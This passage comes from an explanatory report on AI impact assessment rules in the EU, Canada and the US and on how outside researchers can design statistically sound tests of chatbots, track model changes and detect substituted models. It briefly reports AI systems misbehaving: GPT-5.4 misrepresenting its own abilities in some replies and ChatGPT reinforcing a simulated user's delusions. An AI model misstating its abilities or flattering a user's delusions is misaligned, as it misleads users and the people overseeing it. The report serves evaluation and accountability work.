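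Deployers must finish the assessment before they first use the system. In similar cases they may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, and they can reuse parts of a data protection assessment. They then notify the national market surveillance authority by sending it the completed template, but Article 27 does not make them wait for approval. The article also sets no date for review. Deployers must update the information if they consider that something has changed, so a deployer that isn't looking for changes may never update it.

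The public will see less of the EU's assessments than of Canada's. The act requires public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, but entries in areas such as policing and migration go in a section closed to the public. Banks and insurers have no equivalent duty. The act's fines of up to €15 million don't cover Article 27, so any penalty for breaching it will depend on national rules.

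None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the Article 27 duty to 2 December 2027. The Commission proposed the postponement in 2025, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

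The act will cover a system that entered service before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that does not significantly change the design of its old credit-scoring model may therefore never have to assess it under Article 27. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The official template exists only as a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments from 16 November 2026 until 15 January 2027 and asked deployers to try the draft on their own systems. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with help from the EU's fundamental rights agency, and its questions follow the list in Article 27. Deployers will have to use the final version, probably through an online tool.

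Others have published their own methods in the meantime. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* divides the work into five phases and is meant mainly for public authorities. The law professor Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, advises EU-funded researchers. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that assessors using Mantelero's method rate likelihood and severity for each right on four-level scales, without using numbers or averaging across rights. Rijo's headline calls this a Commission method, but Mantelero's note has a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance.

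The ban on averaging addresses a weakness of the Canadian score. Good data security should not cancel out a serious threat to people's right to a fair hearing. But without numbers, it is hard to check later whether the assessors were right. Two offices can both call a harm "unlikely" when one means 1 case in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000. An assessor could avoid both problems by giving an expected rate for each harm and never adding the rates together.

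### An international standard, a treaty body's method and a White House memo

ISO/IEC 42005, which two international standards bodies published in May 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers benefits, harms, intended uses and foreseeable misuse, as well as when to start an assessment, who should approve it and when to repeat it. Because it sets no requirements, a company can't be certified as complying with it. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires companies to assess the impacts of their systems and does allow certification, but a certificate for a company's management process doesn't show that its forecasts were accurate.

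HUDERIA is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024 to accompany the Council's treaty on AI. Assessors first examine the context in which a system is used, which helps them decide how much further work it needs. They then involve the people it may affect, rate each risk by how severe, widespread, reversible and probable the harm is, and plan remedies. The method is voluntary, and governments can meet their duties under the treaty in other ways.

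In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must accept the risk in writing. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

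The memo's closest thing to a testable forecast is the expected benefit, which agencies must support with metrics or a qualitative analysis. An agency that promises to cut waiting times by a third can be judged against that figure. But outsiders may never see the figure, because agencies don't have to publish the assessments, only lists of their AI uses.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

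Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), after studying the history of impact assessment in other fields. They distinguish the harms that people experience from the "impacts" that an assessment records, which are measures constructed to stand for those harms. If the organisation under assessment chooses the measures, it will tend to choose ones it understands and can easily calculate, and these may differ greatly from what people experience.

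The benefits office, for example, could measure impact as the share of flagged claims that turn out to be valid. This is useful, but it leaves out the claimant who took an expensive loan while waiting for the money and the person who withdrew a valid claim to avoid an interview. The office might record that withdrawal as fraud prevented. The office could then improve its figures without reducing the harm. Comparing the forecast with the outcome wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would use the same measure.

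The usual reply is that participation and publication correct this. Claimants could have told the office about the loans and the withdrawn claims before it chose a measure, and an advice charity that read the published assessment could have pointed out what was missing. Metcalf and colleagues also want affected communities to take part, so the disagreement is mostly about whether existing schemes give those communities enough influence.

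Those schemes tend to recommend participation but not require it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests including people from affected groups "where possible". Another federal guide, by the Government of Canada (2025), lets the department that commissions a review select the reviewers. In Europe, Article 27 requires six items, and consultation is not among them. A recital, a non-binding explanatory passage in the act, suggests involving stakeholders. *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory process that deployers could follow.

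The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to consult the public on the template, and the Commission has now done so. This may well improve the template's questions, but it doesn't give claimants a say in how their own benefits office answers them.

Participation also creates practical problems. A small council may struggle to find claimants with time to discuss a fraud model, and the same few charities could receive requests from every office in the country. Publication can make assessments less frank, much as the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from writing up incidents. A detailed account of how the model picks claims could also help people cheat. These risks of publication justify keeping some technical details confidential, but not withholding the list of harms, the way the office measures them or the names of the groups it consulted.

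The reply seems right about harms that the office failed to think of, but it is weaker where the office knows about a harm and prefers not to count it. Consultation then helps only if somebody, such as a regulator or a court, can make the office change its measure.

### What happened when New York required published audits

The best evidence on compliance comes from bias audits, which are related to impact assessments. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

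The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75 (30 ÷ 40). American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio below 0.8 as long as it publishes the figure.

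Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (fewer than 5%) had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. The employers with no posted audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't have to post one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

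Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. If 100 employers commissioned audits and only the 20 with the best results published them, the published results would look excellent even if the other 80 were poor.

Enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, perhaps because few applicants knew that a tool had scored them. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline with complaints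 about these tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

The public evidence on Canada's scheme is weaker. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* reports that people the government consulted asked for stronger oversight, better assessments that were easier to find, and a check on whether the existing requirements worked. These are opinions rather than audit findings, but they suggest that publishing the forms had not settled whether the requirements were being followed.

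The same people asked for a public register of automated decision systems. This would help with the problem New York's students ran into, because published assessments alone can't show which systems lack one. The Canadian government launched a broader register of its AI systems in November 2025, with more than 400 entries. Researchers can compare it with the published assessments, although many of the registered systems won't need an assessment because they play no part in decisions about individuals.

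### Making a forecast that someone can check

Even full compliance would show only that organisations had completed the required forms. To find out whether assessments predict harm, researchers would have to compare them with what happened afterwards, and nobody appears to have published such a study for AI systems. Testing whether assessments reduce harm would require comparing similar systems that were and were not assessed.

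Environmental impact assessment is decades older than AI impact assessment, and researchers there have checked some forecasts. Ralf Buckley's *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991) found that predictions specific enough to test were on average 44% accurate. They were less accurate where the damage turned out worse than expected. Most AI assessments contain too few testable predictions to compare their accuracy with this.

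An entry such as "moderate risk of delays, mitigated by human review" is compatible with almost any result. The benefits office could write this instead (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A valid claim is paid more than 14 days late |
| Exposure | All valid claims that the model screens |
| Baseline | 15 late payments per 1,000 valid claims in the year before the model |
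| Expected rate | 20 per 1,000 |
| Data source | Payment records, plus decisions by the appeals tribunal |
| Review date | 1 March 2029, covering the 12 months before |
| Response | Stop holding payments automatically if the rate passes 30 per 1,000 |

The office now expects the model to cause about 5 extra late payments per 1,000 valid claims, and anyone with the payment records can check the actual rate against that forecast. If the rate is 32, the forecast was wrong, and the office has already committed to a response. The comparison with the previous year is still imperfect, because a staff shortage could also delay payments. Introducing the model at some branches before others would give a better baseline.

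The review date should depend on how many claims the office handles. With 5,000 valid claims, the forecast rate of 20 per 1,000 means 100 late payments, and the actual count would usually fall between about 80 and 120. A count of 150 would clearly contradict the forecast. With only 500 claims, the office would expect 10 late payments, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. A true rate of 30 per 1,000 would produce about 15, so the office could miss a serious problem by looking too early.

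If the office alone decides which claims were valid, it can lower the rate by rejecting doubtful ones, so the table includes tribunal decisions. The office should also record the model version and the date of every change.

Existing rules already require some of the information needed to check forecasts against results. Canadian departments must monitor the outcomes of their systems and publish information about how effective the systems are. If the questionnaire also had a field for expected rates, readers could compare the forecast with the result. Article 27 requires deployers to state how often they will use a system, which is a first step toward measuring exposure. The Commission could still add a rate and a review date to its draft template.

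This approach suits harms that are common and well recorded. If a false fraud accusation causes a family to lose its home once in every 100,000 claims, a single office will probably never see enough cases to test a forecast, so offices that use the same model would have to pool their data. Other harms, such as the humiliation of an unjustified interrogation, do not appear in payment records. The office could learn about those by interviewing a random sample of the people it had investigated, including those who withdrew their claims.

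## How an outside researcher tests whether a system works

Outsiders can test any AI system if they can send it inputs and see its outputs. An advice charity usually can't see the payment records it would need to check a benefits office's forecasts. But if the office runs a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, the charity can ask it questions and check the answers. Such a test is most convincing when someone who distrusts the charity could repeat it.

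### Designing a test that others can repeat

The charity first writes down the claim it wants to test. For example, it might claim that the chatbot on the office's website gives a wrong deadline at least one time in ten when claimants ask how long they have to appeal. A claim like "the chatbot is unreliable" is too vague for any result to contradict.

The test questions should resemble the ones claimants ask, including the spelling mistakes and missing details, with each type in roughly the same proportion. Suppose 80% of claimants ask simple questions, which the chatbot gets wrong 5% of the time, and 20% ask complicated ones, which it gets wrong 55% of the time. The overall error rate is 15% (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 55), but a test with equal numbers of each would give 30%. The charity could draw on its own case files, though people who go to a charity probably have harder cases than most. The true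 mix is in the office's logs, which outsiders rarely see.

Next, benefits lawyers write the correct answer to each question before anyone sees the chatbot's. They also decide how to score an answer that is right but leaves out a condition, or one that just sends the claimant to an adviser. If they decided this after seeing the chatbot's answers, they might score doubtful cases to fit the result they expected. The questions should have a variety of correct answers, so that a chatbot can't score well by always saying "one month".

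The charity then asks each question several times, each in a new conversation, because the replies vary. Testers have often reduced this variation with a setting called temperature, which at low values makes a model favor its most likely words. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the October 2026 version of its API rejects requests that use the setting, so repetition now matters more in tests of Claude.

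Graders should not know which system or version produced an answer, but this is hard to arrange for long conversations in a chat app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another language model play a troubled user in 56 conversations with ChatGPT, each 20 turns long. Two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, such as pushing back against the user or reinforcing a delusion. On the ChatGPT website, an assistant pasted in the messages by hand and graded each reply as it arrived, so at least one grader knew which model was answering. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41. The team also had GPT-5 grade the replies, and the main results stayed the same whichever grader they used. This is somewhat reassuring, although GPT-5 was partly grading models from its own product family.

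Finally, the charity publishes the questions, outputs, grading rules, dates, model version and settings. Settings can change the results a lot. In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its own abilities in 5.1% of replies by default and in 1.4% at its "high" setting. The charity should also record whether it used the API or the website. Kirgis's team found nearly twice as much negative behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as on the website, but GPT-5 was somewhat worse on the website. A tester who uses only the API therefore can't assume that the results always overstate negative behaviour on the website, or always understate it.

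If the charity publishes every question, the office can correct just those answers and leave the rest alone. To guard against this, the charity can hold back some questions for the next round, or publish its method for generating questions and draw new ones each time.

### One failure and a failure rate

Suppose the charity posts a genuine screenshot in which the chatbot gives a claimant two weeks to appeal instead of a month. This proves that the chatbot can make this error. If the office had promised that the chatbot would never give a wrong deadline, one screenshot would refute that. But it doesn't show whether the error affects one claimant in five or one in a million.

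The office can reply that it has fixed the problem, and this may well be true, because its staff can add a rule for that question in an afternoon. The charity can ask the question again, but one correct answer is weak evidence of a fix. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline 15% of the time, it will still pass a single retry 85% of the time if nobody has changed anything. It would pass ten in a row about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). The charity needs about 20 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and they still wouldn't show whether the chatbot answers correctly when a claimant words the question differently.

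If the charity instead reports that the chatbot got 45 out of 300 representative questions wrong, the office can't just reply "we fixed it", because correcting those 45 answers does little for the thousands of questions that nobody tested. The office has to produce data, either logs showing that claimants rarely ask such questions or a lower error rate on a fresh sample. A low error rate wouldn't justify dismissing the screenshot, though, because a chatbot that is right 99.9% of the time can still have misled that claimant.

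### How many trials a claim needs

With 45 failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is 15%, but another 300 trials would give a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, where p is the failure rate and n the number of trials:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 300) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, from 11% to 19%. This range supports the charity's claim of at least one wrong answer in ten. With 15 failures in 100 trials, the rate would be the same, but the range would run from 8% to 22%, which wouldn't support the claim.

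The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the charity asked 30 questions ten times each, they wouldn't be, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. With ten repeats and ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the range widens to about 6–24%. The charity would learn more from 300 different questions. Kirgis and colleagues allowed for this problem by calculating their margins of error from the differences between whole conversations, not between their 1,120 graded replies. They had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route.

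A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials.

A good system can easily fall short of that standard of proof. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, the tester would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

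Comparing two versions takes more trials than many people expect. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of trials for each version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 15% to 10%, this formula gives 683 trials of each version, and a slightly more exact one gives 686, so a tester should plan for about 690. With only 300 trials of each version, the test would miss such a fall more than half the time.

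| What the tester wants to show | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| A rate of 15%, give or take 4 points | 300 |
| A rate below 1 in 100 | 300, with no failures |
| A rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, with no failures |
| A fall from 15% to 10% | 690 of each version |
| A fall from 15% to 12.5% | 3,000 of each version |

Running the model is often the cheap part of a test. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Google's announcements, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, 3,000 short exchanges with 500 tokens in and 1,000 out would cost $66. Long conversations cost much more because the program sends the whole history again at each turn. 3,000 conversations of 20 turns, with 100 tokens in each message and 500 in each reply, would cost about $2,000 before any discount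 for repeated input. Human grading can easily cost more than either. If two people each spend two minutes on each of 3,000 answers, grading takes 200 hours in total.

Usage limits can be a bigger obstacle than price, especially in the chat apps most people use. If an app allowed 50 questions a day, 3,000 trials would take 60 days, and the company might change the model in the meantime. Opening extra accounts to go faster may break the company's terms. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that some developers offered researchers free or discounted API use, in a report for the Mozilla Foundation titled *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. At the time, applicants to Anthropic and OpenAI waited about four to six weeks for a decision.

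### Why results expire

In 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions on several tasks. One was to reason step by step and say whether a number was prime (divisible only by itself and 1). The result that attracted the most attention, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, was a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 numbers.

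One test of GPT-4 asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. They left out any with such a divisor below 30, so that the model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's usual answer had changed, and that the test wasn't evidence of lost ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from an initial round of training that is too expensive to repeat often. Companies regularly adjust how the model responds through cheaper training afterwards.

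Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy fell less between the March and June versions, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which was correct for about half of them. The March version's answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four, the length of "[No]". When the team didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the gap was much smaller, with accuracy of 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June.

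The March version did well on one test and badly on the other because the tests used different composites. If its score on the primes was still 97.6%, its overall score of 84.0% implies that it got about 70% of Chen's composites right. Chen's team picked composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. GPT-4 could probably spot easy ones while writing out its steps, and mostly guessed at the hard ones. The objection to the original headline is therefore valid, but the June version had still stopped following an instruction that used to improve its answers. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, a change in behavior can break a customer's product just as badly as a loss of ability.

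They also objected to a test of GPT-4's programming because it counted an answer as a failure if the model had put extra text around the code, without checking whether the code worked. Both criticisms were possible because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the model's responses.

A tester who compares versions also needs to know how much a single version's answers vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen's team also measured this variation, at 2.8% and 7.0%. On a second mathematical task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, far more than ordinary variation would explain.

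OpenAI had given the March and June versions separate names, but a company can also change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared the results with an August run of the same 14 scenarios. The August replies had about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but in October the positive behaviour outweighed the negative by a similar margin. The word "latest" in the name indicates that OpenAI can point it at a new version at any time.

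Even a fixed model can behave differently if the company changes the system around it. Harrington and Vermeulen give the example of image generators from OpenAI and Google, which added text to users' prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. Such filters can change quickly, and researchers can't detect the change from the model's version number alone.

### Checking which model is answering

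Many companies sell access to models they didn't build, and they can save money by running a compressed copy or a cheaper model under the same name. A tester who doesn't notice will publish results about the wrong model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check for models whose weights are public. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model, sends the same 25 or so prompts to the copy and to the service, and collects about ten replies to each prompt from both. A program then compares replies to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which they have the same character:

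distance = average matches within the copy's replies + average matches within the service's replies − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose two replies from the copy match at 90 positions on average, two from the service match at 110, and a reply from the copy matches one from the service at 80. The distance is 90 + 110 − 2 × 80 = 40. If the service ran the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 40, the program can shuffle the replies between the two piles many times and count how often the distance is at least 40.

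In simulations, the test typically caught an altered model about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, chance would account for less than one of these. A difference doesn't prove that a service is worse or that anyone meant to deceive, since a company might have added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers in the study. All of Together AI's services passed.

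The check is less useful for models such as Claude or GPT-5, because outsiders have no trusted copy. They can, however, compare a reseller with the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for unofficial resellers, which are popular in countries where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access. The team found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers. At three of the most popular, 11 of the 24 models tested failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Some of the 187 papers may therefore have reported results for models that their authors never used. This is a strong reason to publish the service's address as well as the model's name.

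A different method detects changes over time. Before a model produces a token, it gives each candidate a probability, and some services return these probabilities with the reply. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and watched for shifts in the probabilities of the first token. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months, and none among the 19 OpenAI services they followed. At GPT-4.1 prices, this monitoring costs 14 cents a year for each service, compared with $146 for Gao's test. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned the probabilities, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the team asked four of the companies about the changes, two said they couldn't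 share details and two didn't reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without access to its output probabilities. The method searches for prompts to which the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, because a small change in the model can visibly change how often each answer appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text. It works best at low temperature, so it may be less effective where a company has removed the temperature setting.

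*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a good audit must rarely accuse an honest provider and must still work when a dishonest one tries to evade it. Two methods from autumn 2026 address these problems. In *AgentProv* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that text-based tests can wrongly flag a provider that has merely added its own instructions to the prompt. Their method looks at which software tools the model selects. It caught every substitution among 630 pairs of models and wrongly flagged 7% of honest services with added instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) targets providers that send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model. It detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarm rates of up to 6.9% for honest services.

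Those error rates are too high for a public accusation based on one test. If 5 of 100 providers cheated, a test that caught 69% of them and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the others would flag three or four cheats and six or seven honest companies. An auditor should retest any flagged provider before naming it.

### Dated versions, notice and retired models

To compare results over several years, researchers need model versions that stay fixed under a dated name, and they need to be told when the model or the filters around it change. In the 2023 dispute, the programmer Willison (2023) said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Dated versions are now common for models sold through APIs, but it is harder to tell which version a chat app is using.

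Researchers also need access to old versions of models, which companies regularly withdraw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ in how much notice they give and in what happens when someone requests a retired model. The table shows their practices as of early December 2026.

| Company | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | They fail | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
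| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialised variants, but perhaps only 2 weeks for previews | They fail | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | 14 to 29 days in the recent cases | A newer model answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on 2 November 2026, rerouting from 1 December 2026 |

OpenAI makes exceptions to its minimum notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. It announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice rather than six.

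Google's rerouting keeps customers' software running, but it can mislead researchers. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A university that runs the same test every month without reading the release notes could record a sudden change in Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was actually testing Gemini 3.8 Flash. An error message would prevent this mistake, and Google typically returns one for retired models on its separate Cloud platform.

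A company can retire a model before research on it is published. Kirgis and colleagues published their tests of two models in April 2026, but OpenAI had scheduled one of them, chatgpt-4o-latest, for removal on 17 February, according to its *Deprecations* page. Readers who doubted the GPT-4o results could check the grading but couldn't repeat the API test.

Companies have a reasonable case for retiring models. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps available. It acknowledges that retirement restricts research, and has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. This makes later access possible, but outsiders can't test a retired model until Anthropic runs it again. The one notable exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which retired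 in January 2026 but which anyone can apply to use through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company hasn't promised the same for other models. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a retired model, but a small charity is unlikely to be able to afford it.

Reopening each old model to researchers for a few days a year would probably cost much less than keeping it available all the time. If companies don't do this, testers can still run the old and new versions side by side before the old one closes. The 1,380 trials needed to detect a fall from 15% to 10% would fit easily into Anthropic's 60-day notice period if testers already had the questions and the money. A researcher who first had to wait four to six weeks for free credits would have little time left. Google gave two weeks' notice before rerouting Gemini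 4 Argon, so that researcher would have had no time to test it.

Saved outputs help only with questions that someone has already asked the model. Anyone can still regrade the GPT-4 answers that Chen and colleagues published. Researchers can ask GPT-4o new questions through OpenAI's standard API until 14 January 2027.

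## What outside tests have found

Outside testers have found that some widely used products give bad answers, and have confirmed some of the companies' claims. Some tests needed only a web browser, while others needed years of hospital records.

### News answers from four AI assistants

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, checked how accurately AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. They needed only the access any user has.

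The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. In a typical case, an assistant attributes a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other three had them in fewer than 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems. The EBU (2025) described the issue as systemic and not tied to any one assistant. All four did make mistakes, but the differences between them matter to anyone choosing one.

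Journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misstates their own reporting. But their employers compete with the assistants for audiences, and what counts as "significant" is a matter of judgement, so it would help if people without that conflict of interest regraded a sample of the answers.

The BBC had published a smaller version of the test in February 2025, in which 51% of answers about its news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the second round was 37%, according to the security professionals' association ASIS International. The 45% figure isn't comparable because it also covers the other 21 broadcasters. The drop from 51% to 37% looks like a real improvement, although the news had changed between the rounds and some stories are easier to summarise than others. The two rounds don't show whether the BBC's criticism led to the improvement or the companies would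 have released better models anyway. The EBU has been looking for a way to repeat the test regularly.

### ChatGPT Health and medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. One of its intended uses was to suggest how urgently a user should see a clinician. Two days later, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing these suggestions through the public website.

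Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, with and without findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of transport, and whether the patient passed on a friend's opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 prompts. Three doctors independently set the right advice for each scenario on a scale from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

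The result that reached the news was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the doctors did. In 33 of 64 answers about patients who needed the emergency department, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead.

Those 64 answers covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the error rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. In a supplementary test with 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. The error rate across both sets is 17% (33 of 192). The share of real emergencies that the product misses depends on which emergencies people bring to it, so neither 52% nor 17% measures that share.

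OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompts did require the chatbot to choose one of the four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that an open conversation might have produced more hedged advice, but they expected real patients to do worse because patients describe their symptoms less clearly than doctors do.

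Because the team had published its prompts and the chatbot's answers, other researchers could test the objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the basic version of each vignette to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the format. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. The table shows how often the six models under-triaged the same four emergency vignettes.

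| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The format clearly matters, but the most natural format produced the worst score, contrary to what OpenAI's reply suggests. Much of that low score came from the grading. A typical free-text answer told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high, and the graders (two language models) scored that as C. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered most of them safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma case had to be a D, although that is one opinion against those of the three doctors in the original study, who worked from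 clinical guidelines.

The finding about suicide holds up best against this criticism. In one scenario, a 27-year-old says he has thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants without laboratory results, and in none of the 16 that included normal results. The format was the same in both sets, and normal blood tests don't make the patient any safer. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 suicide vignettes overall.

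In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that its new free model was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI credited better models and its physician advisers, and didn't present the change as a response to the Mount Sinai study. It later opened the health feature to users across the United States. An executive said at the time that the latest models recommended emergency care in more than 99% of the cases where they should, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. That figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluations. The same week, a Florida man who blames ChatGPT for a delay in treating a blood clot in his lungs asked a court to halt the feature until independent evaluators found it safe.

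### A hospital alarm for sepsis

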